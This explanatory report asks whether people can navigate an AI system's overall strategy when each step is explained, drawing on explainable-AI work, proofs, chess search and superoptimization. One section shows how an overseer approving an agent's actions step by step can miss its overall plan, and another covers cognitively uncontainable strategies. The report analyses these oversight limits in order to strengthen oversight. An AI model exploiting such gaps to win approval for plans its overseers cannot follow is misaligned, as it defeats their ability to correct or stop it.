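# Whether people can navigate an AI system's strategy when each of its steps has been explained

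## What is the difference between following an AI's steps and navigating its strategy?

A person can follow every step of a piece of work and still be unable to use the plan behind it. For example, a driver in an unfamiliar city might follow spoken directions from her phone, checking that each turn is legal before she makes it. After thirty turns without a mistake, she finds the next street closed for roadworks, and her phone has lost its signal. She could list every turn so far, but she doesn't know whether the route was heading for a particular bridge, skirting the centre or avoiding a toll, so she can't tell which of the open streets would serve the same purpose.

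People who work with AI systems can end up in her position. A system may produce a mathematical proof, a line of play in a game, a computer program or a long series of actions on a company's servers. It may also give a step explanation for each part, an account of what one operation, move or inference did and why the rules permitted it or the system chose it at that point. "Left here, because the road ahead is one-way" is a good step explanation, but it leaves out the plan. A plan, or strategy, consists of the ordered subgoals that organise the steps and the reasons for preferring those subgoals to the alternatives. A subgoal is an intermediate result that a group of steps serves and that someone can recognise when they reach it. For example, nine of the driver's thirty turns may have served the subgoal of crossing the river north of the centre.

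Checking, navigating and generating a plan are separate abilities. Checking means confirming that each step is valid or does what its description claims, which the driver did well. Navigating means using the plan by predicting what comes next, saying what each part is for, and adapting it when conditions change. Generating means being able to produce the plan without the system, or at least the options from which the system chose it. Those options make up the search space, and even for a route across a large city, there are far more of them than anyone could list.

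The driver can check but cannot navigate. A new taxi driver might be able to navigate without checking. Suppose his dispatcher shows him the map and tells him to take the north bridge, because the tunnel floods after rain, and then the ring road. He had never heard of the tunnel and might not have found this route in a year. If the police close the approach to the bridge, he can still work out what to do, because he knows why the route used the bridge. He can navigate a plan that he could not have generated and hasn't really checked, since he took the dispatcher's word about the tunnel. Navigating also comes in degrees. If the dispatcher had explained only the bridge, the taxi driver could cope with a closure on the near side of the river but would be lost on the far side.

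### Local and global explanation

Explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' behaviour understandable to people, distinguishes local from global explanations, which seems at first to be the same distinction. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, define a local explanation as information about how a system processed one particular case. A global explanation tells the user how the system works. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, compare a local explanation to a doctor giving the reasons for one patient's diagnosis without passing on all her medical knowledge. Mathematically, a local explanation fixes some of a model's variables at their values in the given case and explains the simpler function that remains.

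Weld and Bansal's example of global understanding is a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model adds up 56 terms. Most of these are curves for a single feature, such as age, and a doctor can look at them one by one. Predicted risk stays low and steady for young patients and rises quickly after age 67. The curves also showed that a history of asthma *lowered* the predicted risk, probably because asthmatic patients had received prompt and aggressive treatment. A doctor who knows these patterns knows something about the model's output for every patient it scores.

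A global explanation differs from an account of the plan behind one long piece of work. A global explanation of the driver's phone might be that the software returns the route with the shortest expected travel time, given a map and current traffic speeds. This holds for all journeys in all cities. The stranded driver may know it and still learn nothing from it about the bridge. An account of her route's plan would concern a single request, so the field would call it *local*, even though it covers all thirty turns. The terms "local" and "global" classify explanations by how many inputs they cover. They don't distinguish between explaining the individual steps of one long output and explaining how those steps are organised.

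Weld and Bansal come closest to the missing subject in a short passage on planning software. They write that a person could easily spot a problem if a program has produced only a few actions for a remote robot. Larger search spaces could overwhelm the same person, and they leave open how to summarise a whole branch of the options the program explored. Without such a summary, the person lacks the reasons for preferring the plan to its alternatives, which are half of what makes up a plan.

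Even many local explanations may not produce a global understanding of a system, let alone a grasp of its plans. In their 2019 review, Mueller and colleagues raise this doubt about users who explore a system case by case. Evidence on how local and global explanations differ in effect is limited. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) reports work by Lamia Alam with a simulated medical diagnosis system, in which local justifications improved users' immediate satisfaction with decisions, while global explanations affected their final judgments of understanding. Those judgments are a weak measure, though, because people tend to overrate how well they understand complex systems. The same paper warns of this "illusion of explanatory depth".

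### Known parts

In a related debate about what makes a system transparent, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three senses of transparency that other writers had conflated. Simulatability applies to the entire model, and means that a person can contemplate all of it at once or, in his second definition, can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. Decomposability applies to the parts, and requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) still describes the learning mechanism of neural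 networks as relatively incomprehensible, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three categories.

Lipton was writing about models that turn one input into one prediction, so naturally none of his senses involves a plan. Decomposability shows most clearly how a person can understand each part of a system and still be unable to answer questions about the whole. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each in plain words, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure exceeds 150. A tree twenty questions deep can have 2<sup>20</sup> endpoints, a little over a million. Any one prediction needs only twenty answers, and a clerk could follow a patient's case through the tree in a couple of minutes. But those twenty answers would barely help the clerk work out which patients the tree classifies as high-risk, or what would change if the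 hospital dropped one of the measurements.

Lipton observed that a tree's total size may grow much faster than the length of the path through it, and suggested that simulatability might therefore have two subtypes. He also denied that trees, rule lists or linear models are inherently interpretable. Later surveys agree. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a person can't work through a very large number of simple rules by thought alone, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) counts a decomposable model as simulatable only if a human can reason about it as a whole.

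Knowing the parts is sometimes enough. In the pneumonia model the contributions add up, so a doctor who wants to know how changing a feature would alter the score can read most of the answer off a curve. People go wrong when they assume that following each step always lets them predict the effect of a change. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) explains simulatability, "in easy terms", as a user's ability to "think along" with a system by understanding and following each step from input to decision. The driver did this for thirty turns and still could not predict how a change would alter the route.

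A person who can simulate an AI system's planner can navigate its strategy. Weld and Bansal prefer to define intelligibility by "what-if" questions, which ask whether a user can predict how a change to the input would change the output, and they note that anyone who can simulate a model can answer such questions. If the driver could run the phone's route-finding algorithm in her head, she would be generating a new route on the spot. Stepping through a finished list of turns doesn't let her do this, because the list doesn't include the algorithm.

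Lipton adds that human beings have none of his three forms of transparency. People still routinely use one another's plans. A taxi driver can use his dispatcher's plan without being able to simulate or decompose the dispatcher's brain.

### Opacity after every step has been checked

Philosophers of science met a similar problem in computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave what became the standard definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process, and in a proof one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to include. For simulations,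 Humphreys meant the computations, which are too fast and complex for any group of people to reproduce in practice.

The definition depends on how much X knows. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, imagines a "super-scientist Susan" who knows all the relevant details of a simulation's computations and has checked every one. She may know that a variable was above 1 at some step, and that one step earlier it was above 0.8 while two other variables each exceeded 0.1, without grasping that the earlier values are the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if a particular computation had gone wrong. Beisbart concludes that she lacks understanding, and that a definition of opacity that overlooks this is too narrow. No one could know a climate model's computations as completely as Susan does, but a driver can know every step of a thirty-turn route.

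A defender of Humphreys can reply that connections between steps are relevant elements too. The definition allows this, and Beisbart complains that it never specifies what an element is or what knowing one involves. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, also notes that Humphreys earlier asked for the steps to be acceptable "both individually and in combination". Even meeting that condition doesn't seem to be enough for navigating. The driver's thirty turns were acceptable in combination too, since each was legal and together they formed a continuous route towards her destination.

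Humphreys cites the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and someone would still have to recognise the turbulence or the temperature in it. A plan is similarly related to a list of steps. It is a description at another level, which a complete record of the steps may not include.

Beisbart borrows a more detailed account of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Her conditions for understanding why something is so include being able to follow someone else's explanation and, separately, being able to draw the right conclusion when the explanation changes slightly. Beisbart's example is a climate model that projected a global sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. To know in outline why the model gave that figure, a scientist needs to know its starting state and dynamics and have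 good evidence that the program solves the equations properly. He thinks this is not too difficult, but says it is extremely demanding to infer how the figure would change if the modellers treated clouds differently. Navigating a strategy requires this second kind of reasoning, which people may be able to do for some systems and not for others. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, likewise treats opacity as a matter of degree. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, adds that some opacity does not come from the limitations of the people involved. If so, better training might not remove it.

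### What an overseer approves

An overseer is the person or group responsible for approving, correcting or stopping an AI system's work. Overseers often see that work one step at a time. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its storage costs. The agent proposes forty actions, each with a sensible reason, such as moving old backups to a cheaper service, keeping logs for less time, and shutting down a server that nobody has used since spring. A manager approves all forty. The company's records now show that a human approved the reorganisation, but nobody has considered whether the company could still restore its systems if something failed halfway through.

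This can happen even if the manager is careful. Weld and Bansal cite a psychological finding that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true, so forty good reasons may well raise her confidence in a plan that none of them addresses. They also warn that a formally correct plan can be disastrous when the planner's model of the actions, or its statement of the goal, rests on a false assumption. Checking each action against that same model would not expose the assumption.

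The manager's duties also include correcting and stopping the agent, not just approving its work. Mueller and colleagues' 2019 review lists questions that lead users to want an explanation, among them "What did it just do?", "What will it do next?" and "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" A step explanation answers the first, but the manager needs answers to the other two to correct the agent. To stop it, she has to know which subgoals are complete, because a half-finished migration may be worse than either a finished one or none.

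*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises this difference. It separates auditability, meaning that someone can reconstruct an agent's actions, from legibility, meaning that people can understand those actions and the planning logic behind them. It advises developers to go beyond opaque logs of actions and build interfaces that make this logic comprehensible to reviewers. Whether reviewers can use a plan presented this way is an empirical question, and it is hardest to settle when the system found its strategy in a search space that no person could have explored. When people have a sound explanation of every step of such a strategy, how far can they navigate it, and what should institutions then ask an overseer to approve?

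## How can every step be clear while the plan stays opaque?

The stranded driver needed only one sentence about the bridge, which nobody had given her. Other plans would stay opaque even after a sentence like that. The causes are largely unrelated, so a remedy for one can be useless for another. The case for a move may consist of millions of alternatives that all turned out worse. A proof may omit the reason for taking a certain step. The reader may lack a fact that the plan depends on, or may know every part but never have seen the parts arranged this way.

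### When the reason is a search

Suppose a chess program recommends a move and displays the line of play it expects, eight half-moves long (a half-move is one move by one player). Each move is easy to explain. One wins a pawn, for example, and another defends the rook. Explaining why the program chose this line involves much more, because the line has to be compared with the alternatives. If every position offers 35 legal moves, a typical figure for chess, there are 35<sup>8</sup> lines of eight half-moves, or about 2.25 trillion.

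The program can skip most of the end positions. To establish the position's value to White, it has to prove that White can get at least that much whatever Black does, and that Black can hold White to that much whatever White does. The proof about White needs only one good move at each of White's four turns, but all 35 replies at each of Black's, which gives 35<sup>4</sup> = 1,500,625 end positions. The proof about Black needs the same number, with the roles reversed. The two proofs share only the line in which both players make their recommended moves, so together they contain 2 × 35<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 3,001,249 end positions. This is the minimum needed to prove the value, according to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore's 1975 formula.

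The shared line, which is the one on the screen, leaves out every alternative, but whether the move is best depends on those alternatives. A person who spent one second on each end position would need almost 35 days without sleep to go through the proof, and would still be relying on the program's estimate of which player is better off in each position.

Asking a narrower question helps a little. Weld and Bansal note that the right summary of a search depends on the "foil", the alternative the questioner has in mind. "Why not move the rook instead?" is narrower than "Why this move?" But in the same idealised tree, proving that the rook move is no better still requires checking 35<sup>3</sup> = 42,875 end positions, because Black needs a reply to every move White might try afterwards.

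Chess teachers can explain trees like this because many lines fail for the same reason. If the rook is guarding against a checkmate, "the rook has to stay where it is" rules out all its moves at once, along with the thousands of lines that begin with them. A pupil who understands why also knows what would free the rook. When the alternatives fail for thousands of unrelated reasons, nobody can summarize the tree in a sentence, and a person can learn only the eight displayed moves.

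### Valid steps that seem to come from nowhere

Mathematicians call a proof "motivated" when it lets the reader see the point of its steps. *Motivated proofs* (Morris, 2020) starts from a 1949 article in which the mathematician George Pólya took a rigorous proof and asked why readers would dislike it.

The theorem is Carleman's inequality, which applies to any infinite list of non-negative numbers a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>3</sub>, ... that has a finite sum and isn't all zeros. For each n, the geometric mean of the first n numbers is the nth root of their product. The sum of all these means is less than e (about 2.718) times the sum of the numbers.

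The proof begins by defining a second list of numbers, chosen so that c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>…c<sub>n</sub> = (n + 1)<sup>n</sup> for every n. Inside each geometric mean, the prover multiplies every a by the matching c, then divides the mean by n + 1 to compensate. A standard result says that a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average of the same numbers, so the prover replaces each mean with an average. Rearranging the sum leaves each a<sub>k</sub> multiplied by ((k + 1)/k)<sup>k</sup>, which is always less than e, and this completes the proof.

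A patient reader can confirm every line of this and still not know where the c's came from. One of Pólya's imagined readers complains, "It pops up from nowhere." Another, who wants to learn to solve problems himself, can't see how anyone could have thought of such a definition.

Pólya repaired this by reconstructing how someone might have found the proof. The obvious first attempt is to replace the geometric means of the a's with averages. Each a<sub>k</sub> is then multiplied by 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + 1/(k + 2) + …, which grows without limit, so this proves nothing. The attempt fails because an average is close to a geometric mean only when the numbers are nearly equal, and numbers with a finite sum must shrink toward zero. So the prover looks for multipliers that will even them out. These are the mysterious c<sub>k</sub>, each equal to k × ((k + 1)/k)<sup>k</sup>, which is close to e times k.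 They grow steadily, and so offset numbers that shrink about as fast as 1/k, which is roughly the slowest they can shrink and still have a finite sum.

The logic of the proof hasn't changed, but the reader now knows what the c's are for and which feature of the problem they are used to handle. Morris therefore defines a proof as motivated if and only if mathematicians can identify the task each step is meant to perform and where the step could reasonably have come from. In this report's terms, knowing the tasks is part of navigating, while knowing where the steps could have come from is closer to generating. Her definition is relative to a "context", the theorems, techniques and rules of thumb that a reader brings, so the same proof can be motivated for a specialist and mysterious to a student.

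The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers is trying to make the idea precise enough for a computer. Gowers (2022), in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, describes two ways a proof can rely on steps that seem to come from nowhere. His example is the Baire category theorem, which guarantees, under certain conditions, that infinitely many sets have a point in common. A proof might invoke the theorem without warning, after which everything happens to fit. Or it might make a series of small deductions with no obvious purpose until they suddenly match the theorem's conditions exactly. In the second version, a checker would accept every small deduction, but the reader can't see why the author chose them from the many others available.

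Gowers also describes a good answer to "How on earth did you think of that?" You want a single x that satisfies infinitely many conditions, and it is easy to find an x that satisfies any one of them. Experience suggests that one x will satisfy them all if *almost all* x satisfy each condition, and the Baire theorem uses one meaning of "almost all". A student who hears this can adapt the proof as well as follow it. If that meaning doesn't suit her problem, she can try the one from measure theory, in which the exceptions have total size zero.

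Gowers's group is now building software to collect proofs of this kind. Its central rule, described in his September 2025 post *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, is that users cannot type in formulas. They can select expressions already on the screen, pick standard moves from menus, and accept suggestions obvious enough that ChatGPT would produce them early. Someone who needs an object with a certain property can't just write one down, but can put in a placeholder, carry on with the proof, note which properties the placeholder would need, and then solve for it. By March 2026 the group had a working but very preliminary prototype, according to *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (Gowers, 2026).

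Gowers expects some entries to be easy to follow but hard to motivate, and others to be hard to follow but easy to motivate, so he treats the two kinds of difficulty as separate. *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, a 2024 paper, suggests requiring AI systems to give motivated proofs, partly because this would limit their brute-force search. Gowers doubts that a prover can motivate every move in advance. He would allow a little search if a branch quickly leads to something clearly desirable, which seems to be how people work too.

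### When the reader lacks a fact

A plan can also depend on something the reader doesn't know. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes several ways this can happen.

The classic argument is Vingean unpredictability, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move in every position, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must sometimes fail to predict its moves. This argument is sound, but it only applies to people who have to predict the moves unaided. Someone who has heard the plan might still be able to predict what comes next. For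 example, a taxi driver who has heard his dispatcher's route can predict the next turn even if he is worse than the dispatcher at finding routes.

Arbital adds that a system can surprise people without being smarter than them, since it may be less competent overall but searching in a region that people handle badly. The size of the domain also matters. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can't beat a person who knows the basic strategies, because the game is small enough for a person to master.

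*Strong* uncontainability means that the agent knows facts that people don't, and uses them in strategies that people wouldn't recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. For example, people in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could understand a proposal to run river water over nearby surfaces. But if someone showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it would cool anything.

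One reply is that somebody could teach them the missing fact, which is that squeezing a vapour makes it hotter and letting a liquid evaporate at low pressure makes it colder. In an air conditioner, a pump squeezes a vapour until it is hotter than the air outdoors. The vapour releases heat through an outdoor coil and turns to liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve, evaporates, becomes colder than the room and absorbs heat through an indoor coil. An eleventh-century smith who accepted this could navigate the design, though he could hardly have invented it. He could say what each coil is for, predict that the machine would fail to cool a room that contained both coils, and work out why it cooled poorly after leaves had buried the outdoor one. With no electricity, he might suggest driving the pump with a water wheel.

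The reply works for this example, and Arbital's wording allows it, since the people with the sketch are stuck only until someone runs the machine or explains how it works. They also have the same kind of brain as people today. So the example can show that people who lack a fact may not recognise a strategy, but it can't show that any strategy is permanently beyond human understanding.

Still, teaching takes longer the more unfamiliar facts there are and the more they depend on one another. A plan that uses one new principle may need an afternoon, while a plan that uses three hundred may need a degree course. An overseer who has to approve the second plan by Friday is in the same position as the smith before his lesson. And if the only source for a new fact is whoever proposes the plan, the learner may confidently rely on something false. The smith could check by building a small pump and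 feeling whether it got hot. An overseer needs a similar way to test an AI system's claims without relying on its plan.

### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement

Sometimes the reader knows all the facts and all the parts, and only the arrangement is new. One example is the design of gravitational-wave detectors, which pick up ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes. LIGO, the American observatory, detects these ripples by splitting a laser beam between two four-kilometre arms and comparing the light that comes back. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a search algorithm to look for better designs made of the same sort of parts, such as lasers, mirrors and beam splitters.

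With one laser, four optical elements and two detectors, a designer can build 3,000 different layouts. With ten elements there are more than 100 million, each with continuous settings such as mirror reflectivity. Instead of choosing among layouts, Krenn and colleagues used a large grid of optical elements in which the right settings effectively remove unneeded parts. Their algorithm adjusted the settings from thousands of starting points and used about 1.5 million processor-hours, roughly 170 years on a single processor. It found 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, LIGO's planned gravitational-wave detector, in simulation, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager's settings for each target. For supernovae, the best design was on average 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager.

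The researchers then analysed several of the best designs to learn why they worked. Most had an arrangement that looked odd to people used to LIGO. Two weaker lasers feed the arms from the side, whereas in LIGO one laser feeds both arms through a beam splitter. The beam splitter in the new designs sits at the corner of an L, and light leaves the corner by two exits. If the two lasers are exactly out of step, the ordinary laser light has opposite signs at the two exits, while the gravitational-wave signal has the same sign at both. A mirror across one exit then makes the laser light cancel and the signal add up at the other exit.

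A physicist who has read this explanation knows what the mirror is for. She also knows that she could instead leave both exits open and use the laser light there to drive further components that amplify the signal, as two of the other designs do. Specialists in this kind of instrument produced the explanation after their own algorithm had removed the parts of the designs that had no effect. Their work shows that experts can find the strategy in a design that nobody planned, at least for the several designs they analyzed.

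### A four-instruction program

A reader can follow the whole process in a much smaller example. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that finds the shortest sequence of processor instructions for a given function. It tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. The programmer Russ Cox says in *Superoptimizer* (2008) that it works "by sheer dumb luck". The program has no insight into arithmetic, so it shows that a system can surprise people without being cleverer than they are.

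One of the functions Massalin gave the search was the sign of a number, which is −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. Most programmers would compare the number with zero and jump to different instructions depending on the result. This normally takes eight instructions on the Motorola 68020 processor, or six for a clever programmer. The search found a four-instruction version with no comparisons or jumps.

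The routine uses two storage locations, or registers, called d0 and d1. The input starts in d0 and the answer ends up in d1, whose starting value doesn't matter. The routine also uses the carry, a single bit that the processor sets when an addition overflows or a subtraction has to borrow. The processor stores negative numbers with a 1 in the top bit, so doubling a negative number pushes that 1 into the carry.

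| Instruction | What it does | Input −3 | Input 0 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | doubles d0 | d0 = −6, carry = 1 | d0 = 0, carry = 0 | d0 = 10, carry = 0 |
| `subx.l d1,d1` | subtracts d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = −1, carry = 1 | d1 = 0, carry = 0 | d1 = 0, carry = 0 |
| `negx.l d0` | replaces d0 by 0 − d0 − carry | d0 = 5, carry = 1 | d0 = 0, carry = 0 | d0 = −10, carry = 1 |
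| `addx.l d1,d1` | adds d1 and the carry to d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

Anyone who can add can check this table, and all three answers are right. But many readers will reach the bottom row without knowing why the method works, or whether it would work for all other numbers.

The idea is to compute a number's sign by adding 1 if the number isn't zero and subtracting 2 if it's negative. A negative number gives 1 − 2 = −1, a positive number gives 1, and zero gives 0. The first two instructions store −1 in d1 if the number is negative and 0 otherwise. The third sets the carry to 1 if the number isn't zero, because subtracting anything except zero from zero requires a borrow. The fourth doubles d1, which supplies the −2, and adds the carry, which supplies the 1.

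A reader who understands the idea can recognise it at once in different code, which is harder with the table alone. Massalin also gives a three-instruction version for another processor, the Intel 8086. Its first instruction fills a register with −1 or 0 according to the sign, the second sets the carry unless the number is zero, and the third doubles the register and adds the carry. These instructions differ from those in the table, but they carry out the same plan.

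The idea also helps the reader find inputs where the routine might fail. The most negative number a 68020 register can hold is −2,147,483,648, and doubling it pushes out its only 1 bit and leaves zero in d0. According to Massalin, the third instruction sets the carry if and only if d0 was nonzero, which suggests that the routine should fail here. It still works because the carry left over from the second instruction forces a borrow. The tests that Massalin describes for this function start with −1000, 0 and 456 and then cover every number from −1024 to 1024, so they don't include this case.

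Massalin considered a better understanding of how arithmetic and logical instructions fit together one of the most interesting results, more so than the programs themselves. The trick of doubling a number and then subtracting a register from itself with the carry reappeared in a routine for absolute values. Programmers who know that this pair of instructions extracts a number's sign can use it as a subgoal in their own code.

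### Finding and checking

Massalin's program could test 50,000 candidates a second, since most wrong ones failed on the first or second test number. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. If there were 40 instructions to choose from, there would be 2.56 million sequences of four, which the program could test in under a minute. Testing all the sequences of eight would take about four years without Massalin's methods for discarding hopeless ones early.

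NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that someone can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. For a map of 100 regions, the certificate is a list of 100 colours. There can be at most 294 pairs of neighbours, so a person could check the list in half an hour. But there are 3<sup>100</sup> possible colourings, about 5 followed by 47 zeros, and nobody knows a method guaranteed to find a valid one quickly for every map. Most researchers believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

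A person can have a valid colouring of a map without knowing how to fix it when the map changes. If a border moves and two red regions become neighbours, she can see the problem at once. But if she changes one of them to blue, it may clash with a third region, and fixing that may cause a clash with a fourth. She may have to start the search again, with little help from the old colouring.

When the answer is "no", nobody knows a short certificate that works in general, because the claim that a map has no three-colouring covers every colouring. The claim that no move was better than the chess program's is similar, because it covers every other move.

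This difference also affects what AI systems have achieved in mathematics. In his 2025 post, Gowers wrote that language models do mathematics largely by "guess and check", making an intelligent guess at an object with the right properties, testing it and trying again. He expected them to reach a plateau and struggle with research problems, though he noted that his view might change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major open problems. Days later, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers wrote that he hadn't necessarily expected to see one of them, a problem in Ramsey theory, solved in his lifetime. The Next Web's report on that post, *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, emphasises that guessing is much easier when a single object will settle the question. A counterexample, like a colouring, only has to work once. Gowers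 also wrote that the models can find proofs of difficult statements, so guessing at objects doesn't fully explain their success.

Cryptographers have used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a person can become convinced of a result without learning anything about how to reproduce it. Suppose Ann has a valid three-colouring of the map and wants to convince Ben of this without revealing the colouring. She shuffles the colours at random, so that red might become green throughout, and seals each region's colour in its own box. Ben picks any two neighbouring regions, Ann opens their boxes, and Ben checks that the colours differ. Then Ann shuffles the colours again, seals new boxes, and they repeat the check.

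If Ann were bluffing, at least one pair of neighbours would match in every round, and Ben would have at least a 1 in 294 chance of picking it. After 3,000 rounds, her chance of escaping detection would be at most about 1 in 27,000. Yet Ben has seen only pairs of different colours chosen at random, which he could have made up himself. He has checked and understood every step and is right to be nearly certain that Ann isn't bluffing, but he still can't colour a single region of the map. AI systems don't normally set out to hide their plans like this, but the example shows that good evidence that a result holds needn't contain any of the information a person would need to use it.

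### Opacity of presentation and opacity of the plan

In his 2026 talk, Gowers defines a motivated proof as a *presentation* of a proof that makes clear where the ideas come from. By this definition, the fault in Pólya's example was in the write-up. The same inequality, with the same c's, became usable once someone had explained that the c's even out the terms. The sign routine was opaque in the same way, and one sentence was enough to make it clear. In cases like these, a shorter or better organised account exists, but the reader doesn't have it. Rewriting can remove this opacity of presentation.

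A plan is opaque in itself when every accurate account that would let a person predict and adapt it is too long to use. The chess move would be opaque in this way if its 34 alternatives failed for thousands of unrelated reasons. Ann's colouring may be too. If she opened all the boxes, Ben would see the complete colouring, with nothing hidden by the presentation. But if a computer had found it by trial and error, the only explanation for why region 40 is green might be that the other combinations it tried had failed.

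The air conditioner doesn't fit neatly on either side. A lesson in physics will help the smith understand the design, but rewriting it in words he already knows won't. What counts as too long therefore depends on the reader and how much time they have to learn. A plan that is opaque to this year's overseers may be routine for people who have trained on similar plans.

Showing that a plan is opaque because of how it was presented is easier than showing that the plan itself is opaque. One good rewriting is enough to show that the presentation was the problem, as it was for Carleman's inequality. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the problem is the plan, because someone else may find the idea later. The L-shaped detectors looked like an accident of the search until physicists worked out what the two exits were for. The claim that a plan is opaque in itself is most convincing when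 capable people have long looked for a simpler account and have a complete record to work from, as they do with chess endgames that computers have solved outright.

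## How can one tell whether a person has grasped a plan?

A spectator who knows the rules of chess can confirm that every move in a game is legal without understanding the game. In *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1905) compared this spectator to someone who reads mathematics purely as a logician. He wrote that to understand the game, the spectator has to know why the player moved one piece when the rules also allowed him to move another.

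Poincaré imagined a reader who has checked every elementary operation in a proof and can repeat them all in the right order. He thought this reader would still miss what gives the proof its unity, much as a naturalist who had studied an elephant only through a microscope would miss the whole animal. Reciting the steps is therefore a poor test of understanding, but a common one. The slides for *La lectura de demostraciones matemáticas*, a talk on reading proofs, describe it as the way teachers currently assess their students.

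Poincaré also believed that an explorer needs intuition to choose a route, and that anyone following his trail needs the same intuition to see why he chose it. If he was right, navigating and generating are more closely related than the taxi driver's case suggests. But he didn't propose a way to measure either ability.

### Rebuilding the plan of a proof

*Understanding in mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2024) turns Poincaré's idea into a definition, on which a person understands a proof if and only if she has been able to rationally reconstruct the plan behind it. The paper takes its notion of a plan from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes a plan as a network of intentions in which general intentions give rise to more specific ones.

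In a proof, these intentions form a tree whose root is the intention to prove the theorem. If the author can't carry out an intention directly, it branches into a subplan, and the branches end in single inferences. One of their examples is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every integer n. The author first decides to treat even and odd n separately. If n = 2k, the expression equals 2(2k² + 3k), and if n = 2k + 1, it equals 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Both are even, so the theorem holds for all integers.

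To reconstruct this plan, a reader has to identify the tree, which Hamami and Morris call tracking, and reproduce for herself the reasoning that led from each intention to its subplan, which they call the rationality condition. In the example, she needs to know that splitting the integers into even and odd is a standard way to prove something about all of them. A reader checks a proof line by line, but she usually reconstructs its plan starting from the top of the tree. The last line of this proof, which combines the two cases, belongs to the author's first decision.

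Their main case study is a 1959 proof by James McKay that is easy to check but puzzling to read. It concerns groups, which are collections whose members combine to give other members. The six ways of turning or flipping an equilateral triangle so that it fits its own outline form a group. One member, written 1, changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. McKay proves that if a prime number p divides the number of members, n, then the number of solutions to x<sup>p</sup> = 1 is a multiple of p.

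McKay considers every list of p members whose product is 1. The first p − 1 members can be anything, and the last must undo their product, so there are n<sup>p−1</sup> lists. Moving the first member to the end gives another list whose product is 1. If all the members are the same, this changes nothing, and the repeated member is a solution to x<sup>p</sup> = 1. Any other list produces a family of exactly p lists when the move is repeated. With r solutions and s families, n<sup>p−1</sup> = r + sp. Since p divides both n<sup>p−1</sup> and sp, it must divide r. For the triangle and p = 3, the equation is 36 = 3 + 11 × 3.

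A reader can check all of this, and see that the plan is to count the same lists in two ways, without knowing why anyone would think of those lists. Hamami and Morris would say that she has tracked the plan but failed the rationality condition at the first branch. McKay's introduction supplies the missing reason by looking at p = 2. In a group's multiplication table, each row contains exactly one 1. If ab = 1 then ba = 1, so the 1s off the diagonal come in mirror-image pairs. The 1s on the diagonal are the solutions to x² = 1, so if the number of rows is even, the number of solutions must be even too. The triangle's table has four 1s on the diagonal, for the three flips and for doing nothing, and one pair off it. McKay's lists extend these pairs to larger primes, where we move a member to the end instead of swapping a and b.

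The account works well here because it identifies both the decision the reader is missing and the information that would supply it. She may use a hint like McKay's, so understanding in this sense requires less than producing the proof without help.

### Where the account is weaker

Hamami and Morris also measure degrees of understanding by the proportion of the plan a reader has reconstructed, and suggest giving more weight to parts that require harder reasoning. A reader could still score highly after reconstructing everything except McKay's first decision, which she would need most in order to use the idea elsewhere. The difficulty of a decision is also a poor guide to how much depends on it. The dispatcher's choice of the north bridge was easy, but the rest of the taxi driver's route depended on it.

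Their definition doesn't require a reader to foresee what would happen if the proof or its plan were different, although they expect experts to be able to. Navigating requires this. A reader might be able to point to where McKay uses the fact that p is prime, but it takes a little more to say what would go wrong if p were not prime. If p were 4, the list a, b, a, b would return to its original order after two moves, so some families would contain only two lists and the count would no longer show that r is a multiple of 4.

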